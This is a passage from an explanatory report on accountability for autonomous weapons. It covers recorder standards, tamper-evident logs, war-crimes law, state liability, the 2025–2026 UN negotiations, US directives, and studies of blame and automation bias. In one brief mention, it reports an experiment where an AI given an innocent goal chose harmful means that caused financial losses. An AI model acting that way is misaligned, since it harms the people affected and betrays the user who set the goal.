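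A full data recorder overwrites its oldest data. According to Winfield and colleagues, flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data and recorders in cars as little as 30 seconds. A weapon that patrols for several days would exceed both limits, so it should permanently save the data from the time around each strike.

It should also save every image that the network used to identify the target. The draft suggests that a robot might store camera images every 10 seconds or less often. That is reasonable for a slow machine in a home, but an aircraft flying at 100 meters a second would travel at least a kilometer between images.

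The times must be accurate too. In one of the draft's examples, a user's command to run has the same timestamp as an earlier command to halt, although it comes about 11 seconds later in the sequence. This is presumably a typing error. A similar error in the record of a strike could make it look as if an operator had pressed stop after the missile left the aircraft, when he had pressed it before.

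*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a recorder in a mock accident in Bristol. Volunteers played warehouse workers, and one of them, Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton to help him lift boxes. In the story, Paul scuffled with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul later went back to lifting boxes alone, and a box fell on his face. Two other volunteers, who did not know the story, interviewed the participants and examined the data.

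All the readings dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so the investigators could be confident that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but a fault had prevented the box from recording the muscle sensors. Those readings might have shown whether Paul tensed his arms, but not whether he meant to hurt Mike.

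The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe in *IEEE P7001* ranks how much a robot reveals to accident investigators:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A log of sensor readings, user commands and movements, with dates and times |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
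| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

Each level includes the ones below it. Arkin's governor can supply the reasons that level 4 requires, at least for its own decisions. But the published description of the override report does not mention the recordings and sensor logs of the lower levels, which are needed to check whether those reasons were based on facts.

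The draft has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers and lawyers. A system complies with it by reaching level 1 for any one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant would be misleading. At the higher levels for lawyers, a manufacturer keeps records of its quality checks and of how it assessed ethical risks. In the truck case, these records might be more useful than anything on the aircraft, because they could show whether anyone had considered trucks that carry pipes.

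### Tampering, secrecy and access

A sergeant who fears prosecution or an army that fears embarrassment might want to change the record. The draft for social robots includes a checksum in each entry, a short code that software calculates from the entry's contents. Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but would not stop a forger, who could change the entry and calculate a new code to match.

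A better method links the entries together. If rᵢ is entry number i and H is a cryptographic hash function, for which it is practically impossible to find two inputs that give the same code, then the code for each entry is:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

A change to the fourth entry alters its code and every later one. The army could still recalculate all the codes, so the weapon should send the latest code to an outside body soon after each strike. That body could learn almost nothing about the strike from the code, but could use it later to check whether anyone had altered the record. This method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, for example if Reyes used Holt's login to give the second authorization himself.

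Armies also have good reasons to keep these records secret, because they would reveal where the aircraft flew, what its sensors could detect and which rules it followed. An enemy who knew the school rule could protect his mortars by placing them near a school. Winfield and colleagues recognize that transparency can conflict with security. Arkin's design requires such details to be sent immediately to international authorities, and few governments would agree to that.

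*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes using existing institutions to notify legislatures. Democratic states already have oversight bodies that receive secret operational material. Such a body could read the full record of the strike on the truck and question the commander without publishing anything. This would make the commander accountable to someone outside the army, which a recorder and a well-trained crew cannot do by themselves.

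The oversight body would need to translate broad duties into things it can verify. It cannot directly observe whether an officer took every feasible precaution, but it can find out whether anyone checked the map that month and whether the second officer opened the images before approving the strike. It should pass its findings to the people who write the constraints for the next mission. It should also examine a random sample of the strikes that the governor permitted, since the strike on the truck would not have triggered an override report.

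The truck driver's family would probably live in another country and have no right to see a secret record. The army could give them a summary that leaves out the rules and sensor details, once the oversight body had compared it with the full record. The family would at least learn that the software had mistaken the pipes for rockets.

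## What the law can hold people and states to

A family that learns why a weapon killed someone may also want a conviction or compensation, and both need a legal basis. The four main routes are a criminal charge against the person who used the weapon, a charge against that person's superior, a claim against the state, and a civil suit against the army or the manufacturer.

### Crimes by the person who used the weapon

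The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to direct attacks intentionally against civilians. A prosecutor has to prove that:

1. The accused directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were not taking a direct part in hostilities.
3. The accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.
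4. The attack was connected with an armed conflict, and the accused knew the facts that made it one.

The third element protects most users of autonomous weapons. A commander who sends a weapon to attack military vehicles does not intend it to hit farm workers on a trailer, even if he knows it sometimes makes this mistake. The related crime of launching an attack that does clearly excessive harm to civilians requires him to know that it will.

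The statute's general definition of intent is also strict. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2014 the ICC's appeals judges, upholding the conviction of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, interpreted that awareness as virtual certainty. On that reading, recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is not enough. In the earlier example of 40 engagements in a valley, the commander faced a 33 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike, which is far below virtual certainty.

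Over a campaign of 460 engagements, the same error rate of 1 percent gives a 99 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike. The commander would be virtually certain of this, but he would still not have made civilians the object of any attack. Generals who plan long artillery campaigns are in the same position, and courts do not convict them for that alone.

Other law is less demanding. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, covers attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence.

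The typical user of an autonomous weapon does not want civilians to die but may accept a risk that they will. Bo's 2021 article on the mental element of the Rome Statute's war crime of attacking civilians examines whether the crime covers people who take such risks. If the crime covers them, a commander who ignored a known and unreasonable risk is a war criminal, and one who accepted a reasonable risk is not. If it does not, the ICC could convict neither, which would leave a gap in criminal liability even though the first commander is plainly morally to blame.

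Judges can narrow this gap by inferring intent from the choice of weapon. In 2007 the Yugoslav tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks that killed seven people in Zagreb. The rockets carried cluster munitions, and his forces fired them from near the limit of their range, so they could not hit a specific target in a city. The judges concluded that he had attacked civilians. Judges might conclude the same about a commander who sent an autonomous weapon into a crowded market knowing that it could not tell civilians from soldiers. They would be much less likely to if the weapon made one mistake in every hundred strikes.

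National military law often covers carelessness too. An American court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty, or of manslaughter through culpable negligence. But the army whose weapon killed the victims usually decides whether to bring charges. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not parties to the Rome Statute, although the ICC can try their nationals for crimes committed in a member state's territory.

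In October 2015 an American gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. Military investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the laws of war, but they did not call the attack a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. There was no criminal trial even though humans made the mistake, so an autonomous weapon that made the same mistake would not have deprived the victims of one.

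The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example are different, since a pilot who bombed them would be guilty. The charge would be killing a combatant who had surrendered, and the prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the soldiers immune from attack. The officer who sent the autonomous aircraft did not know those facts, because the soldiers laid down their weapons only after the launch. The aircraft had full information about the situation, but criminal law has no rule that attributes a machine's information to the person who launched it.

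The officer would be guilty if he saw the surrender on a video feed and deliberately let the attack go ahead when he could have stopped it. He might also be guilty if he had ordered that there be no survivors, which is a separate war crime. Sending a weapon that cannot recognize surrender is not quite the same as giving that order, though a commander who sent one so that there would be no survivors would come close.

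Programmers who wrote the aircraft's objectives are even harder to prosecute. They may have finished their work years before the war began, and a prosecutor would have to connect that work with the conflict. The prosecutor would also have to show that they meant to assist a crime, not just that they carelessly left out a rule about surrender.

### Command responsibility

Prosecutors might prefer to charge the officer under command responsibility, because it has a lower mental standard. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit them. He must also have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes or to report them to the authorities, and the crimes must have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly. "Should have known"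 is close to negligence, so a commander who ignored obvious warnings cannot use not having read them as a defense.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires someone other than the commander to commit a crime first. A weapon cannot commit one, because war crimes require a state of mind that, on the usual legal view, only people have. A commander's duty to punish subordinates also makes little sense when the subordinate is a machine.

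A legislature could extend command responsibility by treating the weapon as a subordinate and asking only whether a human would have been guilty in its place. It would then have to explain why the same carelessness is a war crime with an autonomous weapon but not with a howitzer. An officer who negligently shells the wrong village has no criminal subordinate either, and international law does not make him a war criminal for negligence. A better reform would create an offense of recklessly using any weapon, with a proportionate penalty. It would cover both howitzers and autonomous weapons without treating either as a subordinate.

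The doctrine does apply to the people around the weapon. Suppose that Sergeant Reyes and Lieutenant Holt, who in the earlier example forced a weapon to fire on mortars beside a school, had known children were inside and had meant to kill them. Their battalion commander could be liable if the advisor had sent him reports of similar attacks and he had done nothing. The reports would be good evidence of what he should have known.

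Convictions are difficult even in cases that involve only soldiers. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led a militia, over murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country.

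The doctrine does not apply in Sparrow's case, because the killing has no human perpetrator. It could apply only if a crew was monitoring the aircraft and deliberately let it bomb the soldiers. The crew would then have committed the crime, and the officer would be liable if he should have foreseen it.

### State responsibility

A state can be responsible for a killing even if no individual is guilty. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state then owes full reparation for the injury.

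Attribution is the easy part of holding a state responsible for a killing by an autonomous weapon. A state's armed forces are part of the state, so their conduct is the state's conduct even when soldiers disobey orders. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by persons in its armed forces. The weapon is not a person, but members of the armed forces bought it, programmed its mission and launched it, and the party is responsible for those acts.

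The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has ordered large payments without working out which soldier did what. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for violations during a war that ended in 2003. Congo had brought the case 23 years earlier, in 1999.

A breach is harder to show. The articles do not generally require fault, but some of the rules a state might have broken do. The duty to take precautions, for example, extends only to what is feasible. If an army tests an autonomous weapon thoroughly and restricts its mission, and the weapon still kills a family on a tractor, the state can argue that it broke no rule. If the army skipped the tests, that failure is a breach, and nobody has to establish which officer was at fault.

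Victims also depend on governments to pursue their claims. An individual cannot bring a case at the ICJ, and a state can do so only if the other state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. Victims usually cannot sue a foreign state in their own courts either. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian victims sue over Nazi war crimes. A government that loses a war may give up its citizens' claims in the peace treaty.

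Governments sometimes pay to end such a dispute. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had the highly automated Aegis air defense system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran took the United States to the ICJ, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit legal responsibility.

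This route works best for the surrendering soldiers. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognizes, or should recognize in the circumstances, as having surrendered. The attacking state could not plead a mistake, because its aircraft had identified the surrender correctly. If the state argued that only a person can recognize something, a court would have good reason to reject that interpretation, because it would let states escape the rule by removing people from their aircraft. The soldiers' government could therefore demand reparation even though no officer had committed a crime.

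### Civil claims and war torts

Families of the Flight 655 victims also sued in the United States, where people can usually sue the federal government for negligence. The law has an exception for claims arising from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court applied this exception and dismissed the claims against the government. It also dismissed the claims against the companies that built the Aegis system, because a trial about a weapon's design would have interfered with the same wartime decisions.

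Contractors have a further defense from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned when he could not open the escape hatch of a crashed helicopter. A manufacturer is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The manufacturer warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

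Under the last condition, a company that concealed an autonomous weapon's error rate of 10 percent would lose this defense, though it might still rely on *Koohi*. It is unclear how the first condition applies to a neural network. The army may specify how accurate the network must be, but nobody specifies the numerical weights that make it confuse pipes with rockets. A court might therefore decide that the army had approved a level of performance rather than a design.

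In Sparrow's case, American courts would probably dismiss a suit by the soldiers' families. The attack was part of combat, and the families would have to overcome the *Koohi* precedent to sue the manufacturer.

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts that an autonomous weapon might commit a serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, which would leave no war crime to prosecute. She argues that such a violation should count as a "war tort", for which the state that used the weapon is responsible. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, usually without proving a crime. Crootof compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people and judges developed modern tort law in response.

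That version would cover the surrendering soldiers, because killing them is a serious violation. It would not obviously help a family whose relatives died in a careful and lawful strike. In a second article, published in 2022, Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whatever weapon they used. Claimants would then not have to prove a breach, but the proposal is about civilians, so it does less for soldiers.

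Liability of this kind could change how armies behave. In a rough calculation for the valley example, 40 engagements with a 1 percent error rate produce 0.4 wrongful strikes on average. If each strike kills five people and the state pays $500,000 per death, the expected bill is $1 million per mission. Limiting the weapon to tanks in an area that civilians have left cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent and the bill to $200,000, saving the army $800,000. The incentive depends on the size of the payment. After the Kunduz attack, the American military reportedly paid $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate the limits would save only $9,600, and a commander worried about missing targets would probably ignore them.

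A rich state could also treat the payments as a price for killing people. War torts would therefore need to supplement criminal law, as Crootof proposes. The greater obstacle is political, because states would have to agree to a system that makes them pay.

### Whether existing law is enough

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. They accept that a commander or operator who deliberately used such a weapon to commit a crime could be guilty of it. But they argue that criminal law would rarely hold anyone responsible if the weapon did something its users neither intended nor foresaw. Command responsibility would fail because the machine is not a criminal subordinate and because a commander may be unable to predict or stop an attack. Military immunity and contractors'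 legal defenses would obstruct civil suits. They consider a no-fault compensation fund but think it would deter little and carry no moral condemnation. They conclude that states should ban the weapons.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the two organizations added that autonomous weapons would undermine the right to a remedy, including when police use them in peacetime. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition to which Human Rights Watch belongs, told the UN experts in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control.

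The United States and Russia hold that existing law is sufficient. The United States argues in the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* that the rules of distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has the same duties as one who uses a rifle, even though the autonomous weapon selects its own target.

This is correct about duties but does not answer most of Human Rights Watch's points, which concern convictions and remedies. A commander may have a duty to test a weapon and still face no charge for neglecting it, because the international crimes require intent. However, Human Rights Watch's argument proves less about autonomous weapons than it seems to, because victims of human mistakes face the same obstacles. The families of those killed at Kunduz and on Flight 655 faced them, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not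 have helped.

Autonomous weapons make a legal difference in cases like Sparrow's, because replacing the pilot removes the only person with the knowledge required for a conviction. How much this matters depends on how often autonomous weapons would commit such killings, and on whether states could close the gap with something less drastic than a ban. An offense of reckless deployment would cover an officer who sent out a weapon without anyone having tested how it responds to surrendering troops, but not one who relied on good tests, though it is doubtful that anyone deserves to be convicted in that case.

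### The UN drafts of 2025 and 2026

The group of governmental experts had to find wording that both camps could accept. Its draft of 18 December 2025 has a part on responsibility, which begins from the principle that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States had already endorsed a similar principle in 2019. The rest of this part, as GGE on LAWS drafted it, mixes firm requirements with recommendations:

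| Subject | What states are to do | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accountability | Ensure it, including through a responsible human chain of command | Must |
| Interfaces | Provide ones that people can understand | Should |
| Instructions and training | Explain the rules and the weapon's capabilities and limits | Should |
| Violations | Take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress them | Must |
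| Incidents | Have effective internal means to investigate, report and act on them | Must |

A responsibility advisor would be one way to provide an understandable interface and some of the instruction. But the draft sets no standard for when an interface is understandable, and the investigations are internal, so an army would still examine its own strikes.

Under the draft, states should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission through real-time learning. If an army adopted these limits as orders, a commander who ignored them could be blamed for disobeying an order, which is much easier to prove than recklessness.

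The December text did not mention explainability or traceability. By the group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, a later draft had provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, and according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation praised them. Human Rights Watch reports that the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also leaves out ethical considerations and the design and development of the weapons, and refers only to the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text.

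The narrower scope could matter to victims because human rights treaties often let individuals complain to a court or committee, while the laws of war give them no comparable procedure. The loss of traceability matters to investigators, who could otherwise have cited an agreed text when an army could not reconstruct why its weapon fired.

The chair made some cuts to try to reach a compromise. The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed this paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations had objected that "shall" was treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

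Another United Nations transcript records the chair's understanding that whether a system fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets that planners have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets within which the weapon makes its own selection. A weapon given only a category still fits the description. This distinction would also matter in a trial, because a commander who has picked out a formation cannot easily deny that he meant to attack it.

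Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It said that even the word "must" only restates a state's existing duties, and that references to human judgment and control do not require constant direct control. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it would have fewer duties than most of the states that accepted the same text.

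Delegates reached agreement in the early hours of 5 September, but the official date of adoption is 4 September because they had stopped the clock. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that Washington had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

### The November 2026 decision

The experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the following morning. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, citing the "erosion of accountability" among their reasons. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations.

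The conference instead gave the experts two more years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that their mandate is to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts can recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

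Supporters of a treaty cite different numbers. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that favored moving to negotiations, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. At the November conference, around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The ICRC cites 163 states that backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, though not necessarily a binding one. None of these majorities was enough, because the convention works by consensus and the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

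Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accepted it. If the main military powers stayed out, their commanders would be subject to existing law and their own governments' policies.

### United States policy

The Defense Department first issued the main American policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The current published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Defensive guns such as the Phalanx are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military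 need is urgent.

The directive also requires those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the laws of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. American policy therefore already requires much of what the UN draft only recommends. But because the directive is an internal order, a victim cannot sue under it, though an officer who ignores it may face discipline.

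On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The revision was still pending in late July, and no new version appears to have been published by early December.

The content of the update could affect who has to answer for a strike. CSIS wants the definition to cover all the software that links sensors to weapons. Senior officials might then have to review and sign off on a targeting network that no single weapon contains. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the present directive, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A commander who is unsure which rules apply to a weapon cannot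 take appropriate care in using it.

Other American plans point toward less human involvement. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which Directive 3000.09 does not require the department to continue.

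Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange". A single headquarters could make it easier to find the officer who accepted a weapon after too little testing. But that officer would also be under orders to field weapons quickly, and a congressional committee that wanted to hold the officer to the directive would need to see the test results before the weapons reached the troops.

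## How people assign blame and how operators use machine advice

Most wrongful deaths from autonomous weapons will probably never lead to a trial, but relatives, journalists and the army will still look for someone to blame. Researchers have studied whom people blame. They have also studied how carefully operators check a machine's advice, which affects how much blame an operator deserves.

### The Georgia Tech survey

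Arkin's project began with an online survey, which Moshkina and Arkin describe in detail in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. It closed in October 2007 with 430 usable responses. Of these respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking. Some had experience in more than one of these fields, and 116 had experience in none.

The survey asked how responsible various parties would be for a lethal error by a soldier, by a robot under a soldier's control, and by a robot that made its own decisions. The table gives the percentage who answered "significantly" or "very significantly":

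| Party | Soldier's error | Controlled robot's error | Autonomous robot's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 86 | 89 | Not asked |
| Higher-level military | 71 | 68 | 77 |
| Politicians | 44 | 48 | 58 |
| Robot's designer | Not asked | 40 | 71 |
| Robot | Not asked | 18 | 41 |

Respondents rated each party separately, so the columns do not add up to 100. The responsibility assigned to designers rose the most when the robot acted on its own. In that case, respondents with military experience rated designers and senior officers almost equally, at 72 and 71 percent.

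Most respondents evidently did not share Sparrow's view that it would be unfair to blame the commander or the designers. But when Moshkina and Arkin asked about the autonomous robot, they dropped the option "human soldier in control of the robot." Someone still has to launch such a robot, and in Arkin's later design that person types his name to accept responsibility. The survey therefore cannot show how responsible people would consider him, though he is the person most relevant to the responsibility advisor.

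The respondents were also volunteers, many of whom heard about the survey through robotics newsletters and conferences. Another 87 people started the survey but did not answer enough questions to be included. Of these, 43 percent stopped at the questions about where soldiers and robots might acceptably use lethal force. Moshkina and Arkin attribute this to discomfort with the subject. People strongly opposed to armed robots may therefore be underrepresented.

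### Judging humans and machines for the same act

Experiments can compare humans and machines more directly by giving each group of participants the same story with a different decision maker. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle and colleagues described a choice between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which might kill a child, and canceling the strike, which might allow a terrorist attack. The decision maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone.

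About 72 percent of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51 percent about the drone. Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to the AI, the drone and the human pilot, and more than 80 percent said that the missile should be launched. But they blamed the pilot more for canceling the strike than for launching it, and did not show this pattern toward the machines. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, so that launching carries out his superiors' wishes and canceling goes against them.

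If that is right, an operator who stops an autonomous weapon could face more criticism than one who lets it fire, at least when his superiors favored the strike. This would discourage operators from using the stop button, their most useful control.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's example on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and half read that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All of them rated moral responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

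Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. But the AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. Sparrow had expected people to balk at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants did not.

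People held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. They still held him less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bombs. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, the average hardly changed between the two versions. People seem to have moved some of the human pilot's responsibility to the general and left the rest with the machine, which nobody can punish.

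This fits Danaher's prediction that people will want a culprit even when philosophers say there is none. It does not show that the general deserved the extra blame. Participants also could not rate the designers, whom most respondents to the Georgia Tech survey considered responsible.

More recent experiments, mostly about civilian settings or general cases, suggest what affects the division of blame:

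- Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that people blamed whichever agent had violated a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.
- In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI an innocent goal, and the AI chose harmful means that led to financial losses. Participants blamed the AI more than the user.
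- In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

These results are compatible, because a person can receive less blame than the AI beside him and still more than he would have with a human partner. The finding of Meier and colleagues matters most for armies. If blaming one agent reduces the blame for another, an army that tells the public "the system malfunctioned" may reduce how much people blame the officers who bought and launched it.

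### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to make errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in a simple flight simulator. Students who watched the gauges without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the important events. Students with an aid responded to only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to mention them. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the other gauges showed that it was wrong.

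*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments using a simulated drone mission. In the first, 135 participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember which symbol it had carried, then heard a humanoid robot's opinion, which was random, and decided whether to fire a missile.

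When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent in those cases, only slightly better than guessing. They were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they apparently took the task seriously.

The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs. The responsibility advisor gives an operator much the same message. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a version without the robot's warning, so it may have helped a little, but it did not stop people from following worthless advice.

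Trained people may do better. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

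In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent when the advice was incorrect.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they treat as evidence of "algorithm aversion", an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure is probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so cadets should have had an AI in about 524 of these rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9). The percentages for cadets are based on 516 trials, close to that total, so they seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

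But some people ignore machines. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of lethal-force decisions that suggest people may not always consider a decision-support tool's data. Kahn and colleagues give the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as a real example. By their account, the Aegis system correctly identified the airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the information.

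The cadets' low error rate may be partly due to their training, but the task also let them check the aircraft against a guide in the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants could check the robot only against their memory of an image shown for less than a second. An operator who can see a truck clearly on video is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a label on a map is closer to Holbrook's participants. Telling the second operator to be careful won't help him check the label, because he has nothing to compare it with.

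The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way in both cases. This is some evidence that showing trained operators a weapon's test results before a mission would affect how much they trust it.

Automation bias is a particular problem for Arkin's design when the advisor gives no warning, as in the earlier case of the truck carrying pipes. An operator used to warnings may take the absence of one as evidence that the target is lawful, and so make an error of omission. Improving the software could make this worse. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

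### Whether people read what they accept

The advisor depends on people reading its screens. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read online terms by having 543 students sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but those who opened them spent an average of less than a minute on them. Nearly everyone agreed to the terms, and 98 percent did not mention a clause requiring them to give up their firstborn child as payment.

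Doctors often dismiss warnings even though they, like a sergeant launching a weapon, have more at stake than a student joining a website. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

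This decline in attention is called warning fatigue. Anderson and colleagues observed part of it with brain scans in 2015. Activity in areas that process visual information dropped sharply the second time people saw the same computer security warning, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

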